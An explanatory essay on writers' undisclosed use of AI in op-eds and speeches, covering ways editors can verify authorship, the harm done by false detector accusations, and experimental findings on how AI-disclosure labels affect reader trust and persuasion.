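- **Edit history.** Many word processors save a record of changes. An essay that grew over three days, with sentences moved and deleted, looks very different from 900 words that arrived in one paste. But some people draft in one program and paste into another, and a determined cheat can retype a chatbot's draft.
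- **Notes and early drafts.** These show where the argument came from. They are better at clearing a writer than at convicting one, since many people write over the same file and throw their notes away.
- **Chat logs.** These are the fullest record, but only if the writer hands over all of them. An empty log may only mean that he used another account.
- **The version the newspaper received.** An editor can compare it with the printed text and see which sentences changed during editing, and the writer can't alter it afterwards.

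An editor can also ask the writer about the piece. Alpert says many of his ideas come from his patients, so he could describe the kinds of cases behind a paragraph without naming anyone. A good answer would show that the argument was his, but not who wrote the sentences.

The Martello Journal's contributor denied using AI but had no notes or drafts to show, and suggested that a grammar checker might be to blame. The editors were fairly sure the contributor had used AI, but they declined to name the person because they could not be certain and a career was at stake. They left the work online because their guidelines had never forbidden AI.

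Alpert asked whether writers must now document their work in case someone accuses them. The complaint is reasonable, especially from anyone who learned of the need only after publication. But keeping an edit history takes almost no effort, and reporters already keep notes to defend their facts. Russell and colleagues recommend that reporters log their AI use and that newspapers collect a statement from outside contributors with each submission. The Post already collects one, and Albergotti still found 17 suspect columns there. The statement at least means that a contributor who used AI can't claim not to have known the rule.

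False accusations do harm even when nobody publishes them. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than twenty years' experience, told NPR that a prospective client's detectors had flagged a writing sample she wrote herself. The client hired someone else, citing experience and fit, but McGraw blames the detectors. She now avoids certain words and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping to seem human. The Authors Guild says detectors have created an atmosphere like a witch hunt.

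Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld, thinks detectors could help overwhelmed editors if they check the findings. He advises editors to reject a doubtful submission without accusing the writer. That works before publication, when an editor can turn a piece down without giving a reason. Once an essay is in print, somebody has to establish what happened. The Times presumably still has the draft Alpert sent and a record of its own edits, so it is better placed to do this than any reader with a Pangram account. It didn't respond to Dupré's request for comment.

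## How readers respond to disclosure and to exposure

A writer who used AI could avoid a dispute over detector scores by disclosing it when the piece is published, but few do. One reason to keep quiet is that, in most experiments on the subject, people trusted a writer or news outlet less after learning that AI had helped. The size of the drop probably depends on what readers assumed beforehand.

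### What people assume when nobody tells them

Defenders and critics of hidden speechwriters have mostly guessed at how much audiences know about ghostwriting. Testing those guesses would require showing people a speech, a memoir and an op-ed and asking who they think wrote each one. The experiments on AI are about software rather than human aides, so they can't show whether ghostwriting is as well known as its defenders claim.

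*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what people assume about unlabelled text. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans were each shown a short message, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, in support of a policy such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Among those told nothing about the author, 39 per cent thought a person had written the message, 31 per cent thought AI had, and the rest weren't sure.

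People seem more likely to assume a human writer when they read news. Altay and Gilardi (2024) infer this in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* by comparing their results with earlier work. They found that an AI label lowered a headline's ratings by about the same amount whether the other headlines had a "human" label or no label.

In a Pew survey, 76 per cent of Americans said it was extremely or very important to know whether AI or a person made something, but only 12 per cent felt confident that they could tell, according to Search Engine Journal's *Pew: Most Americans Want AI Labels, Few Trust Detection*.

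Disclosing AI use may do the most harm when readers believe that some writers use AI and others don't. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in book reviews, cites earlier research that calls this the "Replicant Effect". Readers now hold this mixed view of newspapers and parliaments. By the same reasoning, the harm might shrink if readers came to expect AI help in every op-ed, much as many Americans expect a president to have speechwriters.

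### Labels on news

Altay and Gilardi ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, Americans rated 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Half were true and half false, and ChatGPT had written half of each kind. Some participants saw a label saying that artificial intelligence had generated a headline, and one group also saw this label on headlines that people had written.

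Labeling headlines as AI-generated lowered their ratings by 2.66 percentage points. Labeling false headlines as false lowered ratings by 9.33 points, so participants didn't treat "AI-generated" as the same as "false". But the AI label lowered ratings about as much for true headlines as for false ones, and about as much for human-written headlines as for ChatGPT's. The writing itself doesn't explain the drop, because participants who saw no labels rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the originals.

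In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon had 1,483 Americans each read a whole AI-written article from an invented outlet, on one of three topics: the film *Barbie*, an international summit or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. Readers who saw a note about the AI rated the outlet's trustworthiness at 5.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for those who didn't. The two groups' ratings of the article's accuracy and fairness hardly differed.

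The loss of trust came mostly from people who already trusted the news and knew how journalists work. People who already distrusted the news didn't rate the outlet any lower. Listing the article's sources largely cancelled the loss, so it may be a simple remedy for stories assembled from published reports. It would help less with a story reported by telephone.

Toff and Simon adapted their label from the website of the company whose software wrote the stories. The site advertises a fully autonomous system, and readers told that have good reason to wonder who is in charge, especially at an outlet they have never heard of. The result is therefore a poor guide to how readers would respond if a familiar newspaper said that a reporter had used AI to tidy her prose.

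### Trust in the person who admits it

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona studied how far people trust someone who admits using AI at work, which is closer to a signatory's position. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when they learned that he graded with AI. Investors trusted a firm 18 per cent less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20 per cent less. The drop that Toff and Simon measured was about 7 per cent on the same basis.

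Even frequent AI users had less trust in someone who disclosed using AI. Trust also fell when the person said that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had reviewed what it produced.

Schilke told Ober that trust drops even further when a third party reveals the AI use, for instance after running a detector, than when people disclose it themselves. He called exposure by a third party "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned".

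*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a separate paper by Schilke and Reimann, attributes the loss of trust to three doubts. When a manager tells her team that she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates, for example, her colleagues may feel that this isn't how people normally hire, that she is taking the easy way out, and that the shortlist doesn't reflect her own judgement. In their experiment, disclosure raised these doubts one after another and so lowered trust.

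The first doubt should matter less for a senator's speech, because senators have long had help. The other two apply to human speechwriters too. Ernest Bormann's complaint in 1961 was largely the third, that a borrowed speech misrepresents the speaker. If audiences forgive a senator for using an aide but not a chatbot, they may object mainly to the novelty of chatbots, or think that a senator at least has to talk to an aide.

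### Political messages and the politicians who send them

A label can lower trust in a writer without making the argument less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues told some participants that an expert AI model had written a policy message and others that a human policy expert had. Nearly 95 per cent of the first group believed the label. The messages moved support for the policies by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. People who thought they were reading AI shifted about one point less than those who thought they were reading a human expert, but the difference was not significant and could easily be due to chance. Participants also rated the message as equally accurate whichever label they saw.

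Dan Kennedy wants newspapers to disclose AI-written op-eds partly because he thinks disclosure would weaken the executive's case, but this result suggests that it might not. The comparison isn't exact, though, because Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people held firm views, and their messages relied on evidence and had no famous name attached. An op-ed by Stanley Druckenmiller depends on his reputation, so doubts about how much of it is his could matter more.

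Attributing a message to AI sometimes makes readers more receptive to it. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek found people more open to opposing policy positions when AI presented them. But those readers thought the views came from AI, whereas a politician who discloses that a chatbot drafted her speech still presents the views as her own.

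Researchers get less favourable results when they ask about the practice itself, since a voter can find the argument in an email convincing and still resent getting it from a machine. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) surveyed 1,800 people in each of the United States and Britain about organisations contacting voters on issues they considered highly important. In both countries, people judged outreach through AI more harshly on five measures. They also disliked outreach that openly tried to persuade them.

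Readers may also think less of letters to constituents when AI use is disclosed. In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023), people rated replies to citizens' concerns. They found replies by GPT-3, an early model, slightly more helpful than replies that people had written unaided. A line disclosing that an AI tool had generated parts of the reply seemed to lower the ratings, though the effects were small and uncertain.

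In Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (2025), 71 per cent of Americans said they would like a candidate less if they knew that AI had helped write the candidate's speech. Respondents imagined finding out afterwards, in this and six other hypothetical cases, so the situation resembles exposure more than disclosure. Pew didn't measure how much less they would like the candidate, or whether they would change their vote.

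In the first of three studies in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026), 55 per cent of responses called a campaign's use of AI for writing a violation of norms, and 63 per cent expressed worry. Those figures look less dramatic given that 48 per cent objected even to using AI to allocate a campaign's resources.

In their third study, 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents either read about candidates from one of the two parties using AI to deceive voters or read nothing. People disapproved even when their own party was responsible, yet none of the three groups rated the offending party significantly lower afterwards. Opponents may already have rated it about as low as they could, but supporters and independents had room to lower their ratings. Reading about the deception did increase support for halting AI development, which rose from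 29 to 38 per cent in the second study.

If parties lose nothing for faking a recording of an opponent, they probably wouldn't lose much for an undeclared AI draft of a speech. However, the study measured attitudes to parties, while Pew asked about a candidate. A voter might think less of a congresswoman who didn't write her own speech and still prefer her party.

### Wording, detail and placement

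Altay and Gilardi's second experiment explains part of the reaction to the label "AI-generated". They told some participants that it meant a journalist had written the article and AI had improved its clarity and style. They told others that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources, or that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. The label lowered ratings only among participants given the last definition and among those given no definition, because the latter assumed the most extreme meaning.

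Altay and Gilardi's result seems to contradict Schilke and Reimann, who found that even mild admissions of AI use reduced trust, but the two studies measured different things. Altay and Gilardi asked whether a headline was true and worth sharing, and a reader can believe a headline that AI has polished. Schilke and Reimann asked about trust in a person, whose effort and sincerity readers can doubt even if the work is accurate. A newspaper reporting a council vote might therefore lose little trust by explaining its AI use precisely, while a columnist whom people read for her judgement could lose more.

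More detail doesn't always help either. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, had 40 people read short political and lifestyle articles from a fictional outlet. Each article carried no note about AI, a single line or a full paragraph. The paragraph listed what the AI had done, said a human had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. Compared with no note, only the paragraph reduced trust and the share of people willing to subscribe.

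The paragraph-long note also listed more uses of AI than the one-line note. For a lightly edited article, the one-line note mentioned only an extra layer of editing, while the longer one also included structuring the article and suggesting fact-checks. Readers may have reacted to the longer list of tasks rather than to the length of the note. With 40 participants, the study can't rule out a modest effect from the one-line note.

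Readers who saw either note were also more likely to spend a token to see the source behind an article, and the paragraph had the larger effect. The researchers treated this as a sign of lower trust, but checking sources is also what careful readers ought to do, and one purpose of a label is to prompt them to do it. In interviews, about two-thirds of participants preferred the paragraph, even though it was the version that lowered trust. Most of those who preferred one line wanted to be able to open a fuller explanation, which would be easy to provide online.

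These experiments provide little evidence about how a note's placement affects readers. Prajod and colleagues put the note above the article and told people to read it first, and Toff and Simon also put theirs above the story. Neither team compared this with a note at the end, where the Cleveland Plain Dealer puts its own, or behind the byline, where CNET hid one. A note that few people see will probably reduce trust less and inform fewer readers.

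Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* examined how readers responded to disclosures on real stories from ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland. Readers' existing worries about AI influenced their responses, so even a well-written disclosure will reach some people who object to any AI in the news.

### Whether to disclose or keep quiet

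A writer who has used AI can disclose it and lose some trust for certain, or conceal it and lose more if someone finds out. As an invented example, suppose readers' trust in a columnist runs from 0 to 100. She loses 6 points if she discloses her use of AI. If she conceals it, she loses 20 points if someone exposes her and none if nobody notices.

| Chance of being caught | Average loss if she conceals | Loss if she discloses |
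|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 point | 6 points |
| 30% | 6 points | 6 points |
| 60% | 12 points | 6 points |

Her average loss from concealment is the chance of being caught multiplied by 20. If that chance is 30 per cent, she loses as much on average by concealing as by disclosing. Keeping quiet protects her reputation better if the chance is lower, and disclosing does if it is higher.

The break-even chance of exposure depends on how much the writer would lose if caught. A freelance critic who would lose her main client might lose 60 points, so a 10 per cent chance of exposure would make disclosure the safer choice. If a party politician's supporters would care little about the discovery and he would lose only 4 points, he loses less by concealing AI use even if he is certain to be caught. Jungherr and colleagues' results suggest that some politicians may be in that position.

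The risk of exposure also adds up over time. A columnist who runs a 2 per cent risk with each piece has about a 64 per cent chance of being caught at least once in 50 pieces, if the risks are independent. Disclosure would then be the better choice, provided that she loses the 6 points once and not with every column. She also can't know how good future detectors will be, and readers can run them on everything she has published.

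Most writers seem to expect not to be caught. Newspapers and scientists rarely declare AI use. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) studied 12,977 candidates for US office and found that detectable AI content had risen and that campaigns using it often didn't say so. But some writers probably thought that light editing didn't need declaring, and some candidates may not have known what their staff had done.

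A writer may also disclose because she thinks readers ought to know, and the calculation then shows how much her reputation suffers for it. Schilke and Reimann warn that the penalty falls on people who comply with disclosure rules, even when their work is as good as anyone else's, and so rewards concealment.

### Whether lost trust is a reason against labels

Large majorities say they want to know when AI has been used. More than 80 per cent of Toff and Simon's participants thought news organisations should tell readers when they use AI. Haimerl (2026) describes a British study in which people read AI-written answers to questions from the BBC's debate programme *Question Time*. Over 85 per cent wanted AI use disclosed, but when the researchers revealed that AI had produced the answers, most said it didn't change their views.

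About 60 per cent of the participants in Altay and Gilardi's first experiment expected an AI label to make them less willing to believe or share a headline, but the label's average effect was under three points. People may overestimate how much a label would sway them, or they may want the information for reasons other than deciding what to believe.

The objection to compulsory labels is that they make readers doubt accurate work, as happened with the true headlines in Altay and Gilardi's first experiment. To avoid this doubt, a newspaper might give up useful AI tools, such as translation for readers who don't speak English.

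If regulators enforced mandatory labels, honest and dishonest publishers would at least lose the same amount of trust. Without enforcement, only publishers who obey lose trust. Altay and Gilardi found that labels on some headlines had no significant effect on how people rated the unlabeled ones, so a publisher who ignored the law wouldn't attract more suspicion just because its competitors had complied.

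Readers are entitled to know about AI assistance even if they react badly to it. They decide whom to trust, and a publisher who withholds a fact because it would change their minds is making that decision for them. US rules already require media outlets to disclose business details such as who owns them. Gabe Rottman told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that rules about editorial content are a different matter. That is a reasonable legal distinction, but it doesn't make AI assistance less relevant to readers.

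In Toff and Simon's experiment, the loss of trust came from the people who knew most about journalism, so ignorance alone doesn't explain it. They presumably understood what an autonomous news system leaves out, and their lower rating may have been a sound judgement.

Readers' entitlement to information is a weaker defence of a bare "AI-generated" label, because most people take the label to mean that no human was involved. If a reporter wrote a story and software shortened it, the label would mislead readers about how she worked. A sentence explaining what the software did and who checked it would better give readers the information they are entitled to, and would probably do less damage to their trust in the newspaper.

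In Toff and Simon's study, 15 per cent of participants who hadn't seen an AI label chose the answer that they didn't need to know how a news organisation used AI "as long as they stand by their reporting". This answer is close to Druckenmiller's defence of his column.
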